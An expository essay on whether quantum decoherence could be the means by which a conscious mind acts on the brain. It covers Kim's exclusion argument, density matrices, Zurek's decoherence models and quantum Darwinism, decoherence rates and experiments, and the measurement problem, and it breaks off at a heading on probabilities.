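# Quantum Decoherence and Conscious Agency: Can Decoherence Be How the Mind Acts?

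## The question and the ideas it depends on

Quantum decoherence is the process by which a physical system, through contact with its surroundings, stops showing interference and comes to behave classically, as a billiard ball does. It helps explain why everyday objects look so unlike atoms, and it makes quantum computers harder to build. Some theorists also use it in the philosophy of mind. The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposes that a conscious mind affects the brain by decohering. The physicist Henry Stapp proposes instead that attention acts on the brain as repeated quantum measurements. Both want to explain conscious agency, the capacity of a conscious subject to bring about actions because of what it experiences, believes and wants.

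### Why a classical brain seems to leave the mind idle

Kauffman (2014), in *Beyond the Stalemate*, starts from seven balls rolling on a billiard table. The balls' positions and momenta, the edges of the table and Newton's laws together determine every later position, and nobody would expect a mind to change a ball's path. If the brain is a classical system too, its present state determines its next state, so the mind has nothing left to determine and no way to act on the brain. Random noise in the brain does not help, because classical noise is itself a physical cause. At best the mind is an epiphenomenon, a by-product without effects, and then it is hard to see what advantage its evolution could have brought.

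The philosopher Jaegwon Kim reached a similar impasse without relying on Newton. His argument, from Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, runs as follows when applied to a woman who decides to raise her arm to vote at a meeting:

1. Causal closure: if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
2. Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, no distinct event at that time is also a cause of it, except in cases of overdetermination, where two causes would each have been enough (two marksmen hitting one victim at once).
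3. Actions are not regularly overdetermined in this way.
4. The woman's decision is distinct from every physical event in her brain.
5. Her arm's rising is a physical event with a cause, so it has a sufficient physical cause, and her decision is not a cause of it.

Kim's wording of the closure principle leaves out the word "sufficient", which the argument doesn't work without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) includes the word.

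Kim's full version also covers one thought leading to another. It adds the premise of supervenience, that a person's mental life depends wholly on the body, so that fixing the brain state fixes the thought. To produce a new thought, an earlier thought would have to produce the brain state that the new one depends on. But the earlier thought's own brain state is already enough to produce that later brain state. Kim compares the succession of thoughts to the successive shadows of a moving car.

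The usual argument for the first premise, closure, is that physicists have explained a great many physical events without ever needing a specifically mental cause. A second argument appeals to the conservation of energy, but it is weaker than it looks, because a mind might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the total, as the philosopher C. D. Broad suggested in 1925. Closure is therefore a well-supported empirical claim, not a truth of logic, so a theorist can hope that quantum physics will overturn it.

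*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake, 2024) presents the problem as four claims that cannot all be true: mental properties are distinct from physical ones, every event has a complete physical explanation, some events have mental explanations, and a complete explanation of one kind rules out any explanation of the other kind. The main positions differ over which claim to reject. Physicalists who identify the mind with the brain, such as Robb (2013) in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, hold that every mental property is a physical property, so the two never compete. Epiphenomenalists accept that the decision does nothing; T. H. Huxley compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which adds nothing to the engine's work. Interactionist dualists deny that every event has a complete physical explanation or, less often, accept that the decision and the brain are each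 sufficient for the action.

The identity theory is the simplest of these answers, but Kauffman does not accept it. *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (Kauffman, 2009) credits the philosopher Michael Silberstein with the reply that one can still separate the mental aspect of a brain event from its physical aspect and ask how the mental aspect causes anything. For example, a singer's high note may shatter a glass and also carry a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the note's pitch and loudness. Similarly, a decision that is also a brain event might move the arm through its electrical properties alone. Kim thought that beliefs and desires escape this difficulty, because what makes a state a belief is its causal role. In his view, the felt quality of an experience cannot be defined this way, so the difficulty remains for the conscious part of the mind.

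Other philosophers attack the exclusion premise directly. In a review of *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, Melnyk gives the counterexample that drinking five whiskeys is enough to make him tipsy, and so is drinking the alcohol they contain. Whiskey is not pure alcohol, so these are two causes, yet nobody would call the tipsiness overdetermined. If a decision is related to its brain state in a similarly close way, both can cause the arm to rise. In *Critical Notice of Jaegwon Kim's Supervenience and Mind*, Merricks (1995) argues that the principles in Kim's earlier essays prove too much, because by the same reasoning the atoms of a human body would leave the body with no causal powers of its own. If either objection succeeds, the mind can have effects even if the brain is classical, which removes much of the motivation for the quantum proposals.

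They also face another difficulty, because Kim's closure principle, unlike Kauffman's version of the problem, does not depend on determinism. It makes sense even if some physical events have no cause. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* discusses a principle used by the philosopher David Papineau that goes further, on which physical causes are enough, by physical law, to fix the chances of their effects. In this wide sense, causal closure is the thesis that any cause or fixed chance a physical event has comes from earlier physical events, so a brain in which quantum chance is common could still satisfy it.

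### Superposition, measurement and the density matrix

An electron has a property, spin, that comes out in one of two ways when a detector measures it along a vertical line: up or down. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines both alternatives:

$$|\psi\rangle = a\,|\text{up}\rangle + b\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

The numbers *a* and *b* are amplitudes. Unlike probabilities, they can be negative or complex. The Born rule turns them into probabilities. The chance of finding "up" is |*a*|² and the chance of finding "down" is |*b*|², and the two add up to 1. In an equal superposition, both amplitudes are 1/√2, so each result has a chance of 1/2.

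So far, the electron could be like a coin under a cup, already heads or tails but unseen. The difference appears when an experimenter turns the detector on its side and measures whether the spin points right or left. "Up" and "down" each contribute an amplitude to each horizontal result. For "right" the contributions are 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 1. For "left" they are 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, so the electron comes out "right" every time. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Theory* gives the two-slit experiment as the standard example, in which light passing through two openings builds up bright and dark bands. If the experimenter instead tosses a coin for each electron and prepares it as just "up" or just "down", no amplitudes cancel, and half of the electrons come out "right"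 and half "left".

A density matrix records the difference. It is a table with a row and a column for each alternative. Here is the equal superposition beside the coin-toss mixture:

$$\rho_{\text{superposition}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \rho_{\text{mixture}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the probabilities of "up" and "down", and it is the same in both tables. Nonzero off-diagonal entries mean that the alternatives can interfere, and a system that has them is said to have coherence. The chance of "right" in a sideways measurement is half the sum of all four entries, which is 1 for the superposition and 1/2 for the mixture. A vertical measurement depends only on the diagonal, so it cannot tell the two apart.

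Two systems are entangled when their joint state does not break down into a separate state for each. For example, two electrons can be in an equal superposition of "both up" and "both down", so that vertical measurements of the two always agree. An experimenter with access to only one of the electrons finds no interference, because the coherence belongs to the pair, and that electron's density matrix is exactly that of the coin-toss mixture. Decoherence is the same thing on a large scale. A system becomes entangled with the air, light or water around it, and the off-diagonal entries of its own density matrix shrink almost to zero.

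An isolated quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation. This change, called unitary evolution, is deterministic and reversible, and it turns superpositions into other superpositions. This creates a problem for measurement. A detector is a physical object, so if the equation applies to it too, it should become entangled with the electron, in a superposition of reading "up" and reading "down". But experimenters only ever see one reading. Many textbooks therefore add a collapse, a jump from the superposition to one actual outcome, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Whether collapse really happens is disputed. Kauffman assumes that measurement is a real and undetermined event, and sets aside Bohm's theory and the many-worlds view (in which every outcome occurs), neither of which includes collapse. Decoherence is no substitute for collapse. *Decoherence, the measurement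 problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics* reproduces a passage in which the physicists Kiefer and Joos call claims that the two are equivalent "certainly unfounded".

### What a mechanism of conscious agency must provide

A quantum process in the brain must meet four requirements to count as the way the woman at the meeting raises her arm. It must affect what she does, depend on her conscious state, give her control over the action rather than leave it to chance, and be feasible in living tissue.

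The mechanism must make a difference to what her body does. If her arm would have gone up the same way without it, it explains nothing about her action. *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two cases that show why this test is harder to apply than it sounds. It may be true that the storm would not have come if the barometer had not fallen, but the barometer does not cause the storm; a drop in air pressure causes both. And a person who touches a hot stove pulls their hand back before they feel pain, though it is natural to say that the pain made the hand move. The decision must therefore contribute to the arm movement itself, not just occur along with it.

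What happens must also depend on her conscious state. She raises her arm because she supports the motion, and she would have kept it down if she had opposed the motion. A stray quantum event in a nerve cell might determine whether her arm goes up, but if the event would have occurred whatever she thought or felt, the movement was a twitch. This requirement is easy to overlook in a theory that begins by calling some quantum process "mind", because the name does not show that the process is linked to what the person experiences.

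An action can depend on an agent's conscious state without the agent controlling it. Suppose her decision to vote triggers a quantum event that sends her arm up half the time and leaves it down the other half. Her conscious state has then made a difference, but which way she votes is luck. Kauffman writes that quantum chance alone gives a free will that is "merely random" and not responsible, since a killer would just happen to kill. But control does not require complete determinism. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, allow an agent to choose with some randomness, for instance by picking better options more often than worse ones. They rule out only completely random selection, because it could not serve a goal.

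Finally, the mechanism must work in living tissue, which is warm, wet and crowded with molecules. It must last long enough and reach far enough to affect the nerve cells that drive the arm muscles. A proposal can meet the other three requirements in theory and still fail this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004), there is no reasonable doubt that quantum events occur and have effects in the brain, as they do in all matter, but it is controversial whether they matter for the brain activity that goes with mental life. In 2009, Kauffman himself considered the quantum mind hypothesis improbable but not ruled out.

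### Three roles for decoherence

Writers on mind and quantum physics give decoherence very different roles. In most of the debate, it is an obstacle, because a theory that places the mind in coherent quantum states needs those states to survive, and contact with surrounding molecules destroys coherence quickly. Kauffman says decoherence normally takes about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), while neural activity takes milliseconds, about a trillion times longer. He recalls that ten or twenty years before he wrote, physicists would have laughed at the idea of quantum coherence in the brain.

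Kauffman's own proposal makes decoherence, the supposed obstacle, the means by which the mind acts. He argues that when the quantum mind decoheres, the classical state of the brain changes, and that because decoherence is not a causal process, the mind can have consequences for the brain without causing anything. This is meant to let the mind affect the brain without violating the causal closure of the physical world. Unusually, his theory needs the brain both to lose coherence, so that the mind can have effects, and to regain it, so that the mind can have effects again.

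Decoherence could also be necessary for agents to exist at all, whether or not it is how any of them acts. When a system interacts with its environment, certain states remain stable, usually ones with a fairly definite position. These states, known as the pointer basis, can serve as records that other systems copy. Adlam and colleagues argue that an agent needs such copying, both to build a model of the world and to try out alternative actions on it, and that a system evolving unitarily with neither decoherence nor collapse cannot copy reliably. *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?* (2026) extends the point to heredity, which also depends on copying records. If this is right, the woman at the meeting, like any deliberating agent, could not weigh up her vote without classical resources of the kind that decoherence supplies. This would leave open what her conscious experience contributes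 to the movement of her arm. Proponents of quantum theories of mind would also have to explain where the classical resources come in and why, once those are in place, the quantum ones are not redundant.

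## How decoherence produces classical behaviour

Decoherence follows from the Schrödinger equation with nothing added, whether it is an obstacle to the mind, the mind's means of acting or a condition for agents to exist. Schlosshauer (2019), in *Quantum Decoherence*, credits the central insight to the German physicist H. Dieter Zeh, who pointed out in 1970 that realistic systems are never completely isolated and quickly become entangled with their surroundings. The idea was slow to catch on. A journal referee told Zeh that an early version of his paper was "completely senseless", as Joos (1999) reports in *Elements of Environmental Decoherence*.

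### How the off-diagonal entries shrink

Take a system with two alternatives, |0⟩ and |1⟩, which could be an electron's "up" and "down". It starts in the superposition *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, and its environment, for now a single air molecule, starts in some state |*E*⟩. The molecule bounces off the system without changing either alternative, but the bounce depends on which alternative it meets. It ends in state |*E*₀⟩ if the system is in |0⟩ and in |*E*₁⟩ if the system is in |1⟩. The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that a superposition turns into the superposition of whatever its parts would have turned into. The collision therefore produces an entangled state:

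$$(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle)\,|E\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; a|0\rangle|E_0\rangle + b|1\rangle|E_1\rangle$$

An experimenter who measures only the system has to average over everything the molecule might be doing. Physicists call this tracing out the environment, and it gives the system a density matrix of its own:

$$\rho = \begin{pmatrix} |a|^2 & ab^{*}\,r \\ a^{*}b\,r^{*} & |b|^2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad r = \langle E_1|E_0\rangle$$

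(The asterisks mark complex conjugates and make no difference when the numbers are real.) The collision leaves the diagonal unchanged and multiplies the off-diagonal entries by *r*, the overlap between the two states in which the molecule can end up. The overlap is 1 if the two states are identical and 0 if a suitable measurement on the molecule could always tell them apart.

The sideways spin measurement shows why the overlap matters. If an electron in an equal superposition leaves the molecule in the same state either way, the two amplitudes of 1/2 for "right" add up to 1, so the electron always comes out "right". If the molecule ends in two perfectly distinguishable states, the amplitudes belong to different final states and do not add. Each gives a probability of 1/4, so the electron comes out "right" half of the time, as in the coin-toss mixture. For overlaps in between, with *r* real,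 the chance of "right" is (1 + *r*)/2.

Nobody has to examine the molecule for this to happen. Schlosshauer explains that it is enough if a measurement somewhere in the environment could in principle reveal which alternative the system was in. If that measurement would give only an unreliable answer, the interference weakens but does not vanish.

Wojciech Zurek's *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical* distinguishes decoherence, in which the system disturbs the environment, from noise, in which the environment disturbs the system. The two can look alike in the data. If a laser's strength varies between runs of an experiment, for example, the average over many runs shows less interference. But in each run the system still evolves unitarily, and the experimenter could undo the change by acting on the system alone, whereas undoing decoherence would require access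 to the environment.

Decoherence does not require an exchange of energy. This might appeal to a theorist of mind, because a mind that acted through decoherence would not have to add energy to the brain. But the entanglement still comes from an ordinary physical interaction, whose strength determines how fast coherence disappears.

### Many weak contacts

One molecule usually makes little difference, because it bounces off in nearly the same way whichever alternative it meets, and *r* stays close to 1. A model that Zurek introduced in the early 1980s shows how small contacts add up. In this model the system is one spin and the environment is *N* other spins, which interact with the system but not with each other. Each environment spin starts in an equal superposition of "up" and "down", so it points sideways. The system's state |0⟩ rotates it one way around the vertical axis, and |1⟩ rotates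 it the other way. If *g* is the strength of the interaction for a particular environment spin, that spin has one of two states after a time *t*:

$$|E_0\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(e^{-igt}|\text{up}\rangle + e^{igt}|\text{down}\rangle\right) \qquad |E_1\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(e^{igt}|\text{up}\rangle + e^{-igt}|\text{down}\rangle\right)$$

The overlap of these two states is cos(2*gt*). For independent spins the overlaps multiply, so the whole environment gives a product of *N* cosines:

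$$r(t) = \cos(2g_1t)\times\cos(2g_2t)\times\cdots\times\cos(2g_Nt)$$

Suppose there are 20 environment spins and, at some moment, each cosine equals 0.5. Then *r* is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and the system's probability of coming out "right" has fallen from 1 to about 0.5000005.

Much weaker contacts have the same effect if there are enough of them. When a spin has rotated only enough to give a factor of 0.99, the best possible measurement on it would identify the system's alternative only 57 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. About 1,375 such spins also bring *r* down to one in a million. The strengths *g* normally differ from spin to spin, so the cosines soon get out of phase and *r* stays small for a long time, although in a finite model it eventually rises again. In many models with large environments, *r* falls exponentially, and the decoherence time is the time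 it takes to fall to about a third.

The diagonal entries never change in the model. If a brain were somehow in an equal superposition of a state that leads to "arm up" and one that leads to "arm down", and the environment distinguished the two, decoherence would leave the chances at one half each. Decoherence could affect the arm only by removing interference that would otherwise have influenced later events, as it does for the electron in the sideways measurement.

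### Why some states survive and others do not

A system in |0⟩ or |1⟩ rotates the environment spins, but it stays in that state and does not become entangled with them. Only superpositions of the two lose coherence, so |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the pointer basis of this model. A different interaction would have produced a different basis. If the environment spins had responded to whether the system pointed right or left, "right" and "left" would have been stable, and "up" and "down", which are superpositions of them, would have decohered.

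A quantity is generally stable if it commutes with the part of the system's energy that describes the interaction, meaning the interaction does not change states with a definite value of that quantity. The forces between particles mostly depend on the distance between them, so the environment usually responds to position. This is why tables and billiard balls have definite positions and are never found in superpositions of two places.

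Molecules can show the same effect. A sugar molecule comes in a left-handed and a right-handed form, but its lowest energy state, the one an isolated molecule would settle into, is a superposition of both. Chemists find only left-handed or right-handed sugar because surrounding molecules scatter differently off the two forms.

If the environment is slow compared with the system's own motion, it responds only to quantities that stay constant, such as energy, so the stable states are those of definite energy rather than definite position. In intermediate cases, physicists calculate how quickly different starting states become entangled with the environment and look for the ones that do so most slowly. For a particle that oscillates in a warm environment, these are compact wave packets, whose position and momentum are both as definite as quantum mechanics allows. They are the closest quantum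 equivalent of Kauffman's billiard balls. Some superpositions also survive because the environment responds to each of their alternatives in exactly the same way, and engineers use such states to protect information in quantum computers.

None of these criteria involves an observer or a mind. The physical interaction determines the pointer basis, so a person who wanted a different basis would have to change the interaction.

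### How many observers come to agree

Decoherence theory describes what happens to the system, and Zurek later studied what ends up in the environment. In the model with 20 spins, when each factor is 0.5, any five spins have a joint overlap of 1/32. The best measurement on those five would reveal whether the system was in |0⟩ or |1⟩ about 99.98 percent of the time. The 20 spins form four separate groups of five, so four observers could each measure a different group, without measuring the system, and almost always report the same alternative. None of them could learn in this way whether the system had been pointing right or left.

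Zurek calls this spread of copies quantum Darwinism, a main subject of his book *Decoherence and Quantum Darwinism* (2025). In the biological comparison, pointer states are the fittest because they leave the most "descendants" in the environment. Everyday vision works in much the same way. People at a meeting see the table by each catching a different tiny fraction of the light scattered off it. They agree about where the table is because every fraction contains nearly the same information about its position. On this account, a property is objective when many people can find it out separately without disturbing it.

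The evidence for quantum Darwinism comes mostly from models, though Schlosshauer also cites two small experiments. One used entangled photons, and the other used a defect in a diamond as the system and nearby atomic nuclei as its environment. In some models, however, the environment has a kind of memory, and information flows back from it into the system, which prevents stable copies from building up.

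Zurek applies the same reasoning to observers. He treats them as physical systems that acquire, store and process information, and points out that a memory is a physical state exposed to its surroundings. A superposition of two different memories would therefore decohere like any other. If he is right, the world looks classical to people because of how their bodies and surroundings interact, and consciousness plays no special part. Agreement among observers does not determine which alternative they will agree on, since the joint state still contains both.

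### How fast it happens

Joos and Zeh (1985), in *The Emergence of Classical Properties Through Interaction with the Environment*, calculated how quickly scattered molecules and light destroy a superposition of two positions. For two positions separated by a distance Δ*x*, they found that the off-diagonal entry shrinks by a factor of

$$e^{-\Lambda\,(\Delta x)^2\,t}$$

The localisation rate, Λ, depends on the object and on what is hitting it. The table gives values of Λ, in cm⁻² s⁻¹, for a dust grain with a radius of a hundredth of a millimetre and for a large molecule a thousand times smaller.

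| Surroundings | Dust grain (10⁻³ cm) | Large molecule (10⁻⁶ cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 10³⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Laboratory vacuum | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Sunlight | 10²¹ | 10¹³ |
| Heat radiation at room temperature | 10¹⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Cosmic background radiation | 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² |

The decoherence time is 1 divided by the product of Λ and the square of the separation. For a large molecule in a superposition of two places 10⁻⁶ cm apart, about its own size, room-temperature radiation would take a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to destroy the coherence. Sunlight would take a tenth of a second. For the dust grain, with a separation of 10⁻³ cm, room-temperature radiation would take only 10⁻¹³ seconds. Even in empty space, the faint radiation left over from the early universe would decohere the grain in about a second.

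The same formula gives 10⁻³⁰ seconds for the dust grain in air, but that figure is too short because the formula assumes that each collision carries away only a little information about the object's position. Air molecules have such short wavelengths that a single collision can distinguish positions 10⁻³ cm apart, and coherence cannot disappear faster than the collisions occur. Ordinary gas theory gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ collisions per second for the grain and about 4 × 10¹² for the large molecule, so more realistic decoherence times are a few times 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for the grain and a few times 10⁻¹³ seconds for the molecule. Hornberger and Sipe later showed that a mistake in the original derivation had also made the rates about six times too high, but this hardly matters for figures this rough.

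Published figures for the dust grain in room-temperature radiation also disagree. Schlosshauer gives a decoherence time of 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, but Joos and Zeh's rate in the table implies 10⁻¹³ seconds. The longer time is more credible because a separate calculation in *Apparent wave function collapse caused by scattering* agrees with Joos and Zeh's rate, and only about 5 × 10¹³ photons of heat radiation strike a grain of that size each second, too few to cause decoherence in 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

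An object's wave packet spreads out over time, but Joos and Zeh found that scattering usually keeps its coherence from spreading too. For a smaller grain, with a radius of 10⁻⁵ cm, room-temperature radiation alone limits coherence after one second to a distance of roughly 10⁻⁶ cm, a tenth of the grain's radius. The grain's position still becomes more uncertain over time, but this uncertainty is like that of a drifting speck of dust, with no interference between its possible positions.

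Decoherence has almost no effect on how the object moves. For a one-gram object at room temperature, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, Zurek estimated that coherence disappears 10⁴⁰ times faster than friction slows the object down. His formula has the same flaw at large separations, so the exact number is unreliable, but the difference is enormous on any estimate.

### Watching coherence fade

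Decoherence in large objects is too fast to observe as it happens, so Brune, Hagley and colleagues in Paris built a superposition out of a few photons. As they report in *Observing the Progressive Decoherence of the "Meter" in a Quantum Measurement* (1996), they trapped a weak microwave field between two superconducting mirrors 2.7 centimetres apart, cooled to 0.6 degrees above absolute zero. A photon survived in this cavity for 160 microseconds on average.

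The researchers sent rubidium atoms through the cavity one at a time, each in a superposition of two highly excited energy levels. The atom and the field could not exchange energy, but the atom shifted the phase of the field (the timing of its peaks and troughs) forwards in one level and backwards in the other. After the atom passed, the field was in two phases at once, like a measuring device whose needle points in two directions.

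In the first part of the experiment, the researchers looked for interference between the atom's two levels. They saw it clearly when the cavity was empty. With a field of about 9.5 photons in the cavity, the interference weakened as they increased the difference between the two phases, and it vanished once the phases no longer overlapped. This happened without anyone measuring the field, because the field contained the information about the atom's level, as the factor *r* predicts.

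The second part followed the decoherence of the field as photons leaked out of the cavity. After a delay of 30 to 250 microseconds, a second atom crossed the cavity and shifted the phases again, which partly recombined the two components. If the components were still coherent, the results for the two atoms were correlated. The correlation faded as the delay grew, and faded faster when the two phases were further apart.

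Theory predicts a decoherence time of about 2*T*/*D*², where *T* is the photon lifetime and *D* is the distance between the two field states. For an average of 3.3 photons and the wider of the two phase differences tested, *D*² is roughly 9, which gives 0.22 photon lifetimes. The measured time was 0.24 photon lifetimes, or about 38 microseconds. Adding photons increases *D*, so a similar superposition of a strong field would decohere too quickly to detect.

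### Interference with heavier and heavier particles

A second kind of experiment starts with an object that shows interference and tests how large it can be, or how much it can interact with its surroundings, before the interference disappears. When experimenters sent fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, through an interferometer containing a little gas, the interference pattern faded at the rate collision theory predicts. Other experiments found similar agreement with theory for sodium atoms that scattered light or gas molecules.

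The heaviest particles so far are clusters of sodium metal. In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) used clusters of 5,000 to 10,000 atoms, about 8 nanometres across. Their average mass was 172,000 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one), more than a typical antibody. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

The clusters flew at about 160 metres per second through three gratings made of ultraviolet laser light, nearly a metre apart. The first grating let through only the clusters in narrow, evenly spaced strips. Confining a particle to a narrow strip makes its sideways momentum uncertain, so each cluster's quantum state had spread over more than ten times the cluster's diameter by the time it reached the second grating. The second grating shifted the phase of different parts of this state by different amounts.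 The third acted as a mask, and as the researchers slid it sideways, the number of clusters getting through rose and fell by about 10 percent around the average.

Stripes alone would not have proved interference, because laser light can also act as a row of tiny lenses and focus ordinary particles into stripes. The researchers therefore varied the power of the second laser and compared the pattern's strength with both theories' predictions. They applied the same allowance for imperfections to both, and only the quantum prediction fitted. They saw even stronger stripes with clusters of 400,000 to a million daltons, but at that mass and speed the two theories predict the same pattern, so those stripes are not evidence of interference. Slowing the particles to about 25 metres per second would make the test possible at a million daltons. As of May 2026 this was still a goal, according to *Reflections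 on future problems in cluster science* (2026).

These results show that quantum behaviour extends beyond small numbers of atoms, but the clusters had to be isolated to show it. A rough estimate based on their size is that each cluster would have collided with only a few gas molecules per second in the near-vacuum of the apparatus, and the flight from the first grating to the last took about 12 milliseconds. In ordinary air, the first collision would have come after about two trillionths of a second. The water and other molecules packed around proteins are therefore a bigger problem for a quantum theory of mind than the proteins' large size.

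### What "for all practical purposes" means

In Zurek's spin model, 20 environment spins reduced *r* to one in a million, so the system could still show interference. To detect it, an experimenter would have to distinguish a probability of 0.5000005 from one of 0.5. That difference equals the expected statistical scatter only after about a trillion runs, which would take more than 30 years at a thousand runs per second. With 100 spins, the number of runs rises to about 10⁶⁰. The claim that decoherence eliminates interference is therefore true "for all practical purposes", in the physicist John Bell's phrase, meaning that it holds in every feasible test but is not strictly true.

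The other way to find the missing coherence would be to measure the system together with its environment. The entangled state of the two is as coherent as the original superposition. Joos and Zeh wrote that the interference terms "still exist, but they are not there". For the 20 spins, such a measurement would have to include nearly all of them, because leaving out ten would reduce the interference to a thousandth. For a dust grain in a sunlit room, it would have to include an enormous number of air molecules, which have since collided with others, and light that has already left through the window.

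No feasible experiment on the grain alone could therefore distinguish it from a grain that is definitely in one place or the other. That does not mean the grain is in only one of them, because the diagonal of its density matrix still has nonzero entries for both.

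## What decoherence leaves unexplained about measurement

Three facts about a spin measurement need explaining. Experimenters never see interference between the detector's possible readings. These readings are always definite needle positions, "up" or "down", and not superpositions of them. And only one of them occurs in each run. Decoherence explains the missing interference, because the detector becomes entangled with the air and light around it. It also explains why the readings are definite needle positions, but not why only one occurs.

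The electron and the detector alone do not fix what kind of reading there will be. Suppose the electron starts in an equal superposition, and |*U*⟩ and |*D*⟩ are the detector states in which the needle points to "up" and "down". After the measurement, the joint state can be written in two ways:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|\text{up}\rangle|U\rangle + |\text{down}\rangle|D\rangle\right) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|\text{right}\rangle|R\rangle + |\text{left}\rangle|L\rangle\right)$$

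Here |*R*⟩ and |*L*⟩ are two different superpositions of the needle positions. Both sides describe the same state, so the state alone doesn't determine whether the detector measured "up or down" or "right or left". The surroundings do, because light scatters differently off a needle in each position. As a result, |*U*⟩ and |*D*⟩ are stable and leave records, while |*R*⟩ and |*L*⟩ quickly decohere.

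The problem of outcomes is to explain why a measurement gives one reading. The philosopher Guido Bacciagaluppi argues in *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025) that decoherence widens this problem. If air and light constantly "measure" everything, the problem arises for tables as well as for detectors. Each component of a table's quantum state has a very precise position, but over time the components together can spread over a visible distance. Physicists then have to explain why the table is in one place even when nobody is doing an experiment.

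### Two mixtures with the same density matrix

The physicist Bernard d'Espagnat distinguished between proper and improper mixtures. In a proper mixture, such as the coin-toss electrons, each electron is in a definite state, and the probabilities reflect ignorance of which one. In an improper mixture, each electron is entangled with a partner that the experimenter ignores, and the pair is still in a superposition. Both mixtures have the same density matrix, so the matrix alone doesn't show whether each electron is in a definite state.

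The two electrons in an entangled pair always agree when both are measured vertically, and they also always agree when both detectors are turned sideways, as the right-hand side of the equation predicts. This would not happen if each electron were already "up" or "down" before it was measured. Because vertical measurements always agree, every pair would then be either "both up" or "both down". In a sideways measurement, each electron in such a pair would come out "right" or "left" at random, so the partners would agree only half of the time. Experimenters can detect this difference only by measuring both electrons.

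In *Indistinguishability and improper mixtures*, Kirkpatrick objects that this argument assumes that pairs in definite states combine into a mixture. Kirkpatrick argues that if nothing distinguishes the alternatives, their amplitudes add, which gives the entangled state and no contradiction. *Error in an argument regarding "improper" mixtures* concedes, however, that a flaw in the argument would not show that the electrons really are in definite states. In *Reply to K A Kirkpatrick*, d'Espagnat denies that his reason for rejecting the ignorance reading was essentially mathematical.

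The sideways measurements rule out the possibility that each pair's complete quantum state is either "both up" or "both down". An electron might still have a definite property that its quantum state doesn't include, but a theory of that property would go beyond decoherence.

*The Measurement Problem* (2015) applies the distinction to single systems. A single system in one of the alternatives has only one nonzero entry on the diagonal of its density matrix. If it has two, it can only belong to an improper mixture. The woman at the meeting has one brain and votes once. If decoherence left her brain's density matrix with diagonal entries of 1/2 for a state that leads to "arm up" and 1/2 for one that leads to "arm down", the matrix would not describe a brain already in one of those states.

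### Why a larger system does not help

Even a calculation that included every relevant air molecule would not produce a single outcome. The physicist Philip Anderson wrote in 2001 that decoherence was what physicists used to call collapse. Adler replied in *Why Decoherence has not Solved the Measurement Problem* with a short proof that decoherence could not be collapse.

Unitary evolution preserves the overlap between states. If two runs start in the same state, the overlap between their states is 1 and must stay 1. But a final state in which everything records "up" and one in which everything records "down" have an overlap of 0, so the same starting state cannot lead to "up" in one run and "down" in another. Decoherence reduces a different overlap, *r*, between the environment's parts of two components of a single final state. This stops the components from interfering but removes neither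 of them.

The air molecules are never arranged the same way twice, but these differences between runs cannot determine the result. Take any arrangement that lets the detector correctly record "up" for an "up" electron and "down" for a "down" electron. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the same arrangement must turn a superposed electron into a superposition of the two records. An arrangement that gave only "up" for a superposed electron would have to make the detector fail for "down" electrons. Adler cites a more general proof, published by Gebhard Grübl in 2002, that reaches the same conclusion under very weak assumptions.

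The argument also does not require a quantum state for the whole universe. Adler points out that a particle can affect a measurement's result only if light could travel from it to the apparatus during the measurement. For a measurement that takes a thousandth of a second, the particle must be within about 300 kilometres.

In *Against 'measurement'* (1990), John Bell had already identified the faulty step in earlier attempts to derive collapse. He examined a textbook by Kurt Gottfried and a paper by N. G. van Kampen, not Zurek's work. Gottfried dropped the interference terms from the density matrix because no known measurement could detect them, then read the remaining terms as a list of probabilities. Bell replied that the remaining terms still seem to describe alternatives that coexist, "up" *and* "down". Losing coherence does not change them into alternatives of which only one occurs.

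Bell noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had assumed collapse and deduced that interference would disappear. Van Kampen reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring collapse from the disappearance of interference. That inference fails because entanglement also makes interference disappear. Bell summed up van Kampen's reasoning as "It is as if it were so . . . so it is so." He agreed that the reasoning works for all practical purposes, but he wanted a theory that stated exactly what happens and when.

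Ball (2026), in *Are the Mysteries of Quantum Mechanics Beginning To Dissolve?*, argues that Zurek's work on quantum Darwinism comes close to showing that decoherence makes collapse unnecessary. Ball reasons that a single classical world has to emerge because all the copies of a pointer state in the environment must agree. But the copies agree only within each component of the joint state, and the joint state still contains both alternatives. Zurek adds that the unobserved alternatives remain mere possibilities. That would leave one world, but it is an interpretation of the quantum state and does not follow from the entanglement alone. Ball leaves open why a measurement gives one result rather than another. He also reports an objection from the physicist Renato Renner that in some feasible experiments, different observers could not agree on the outcome.

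### Where the probabilities come from

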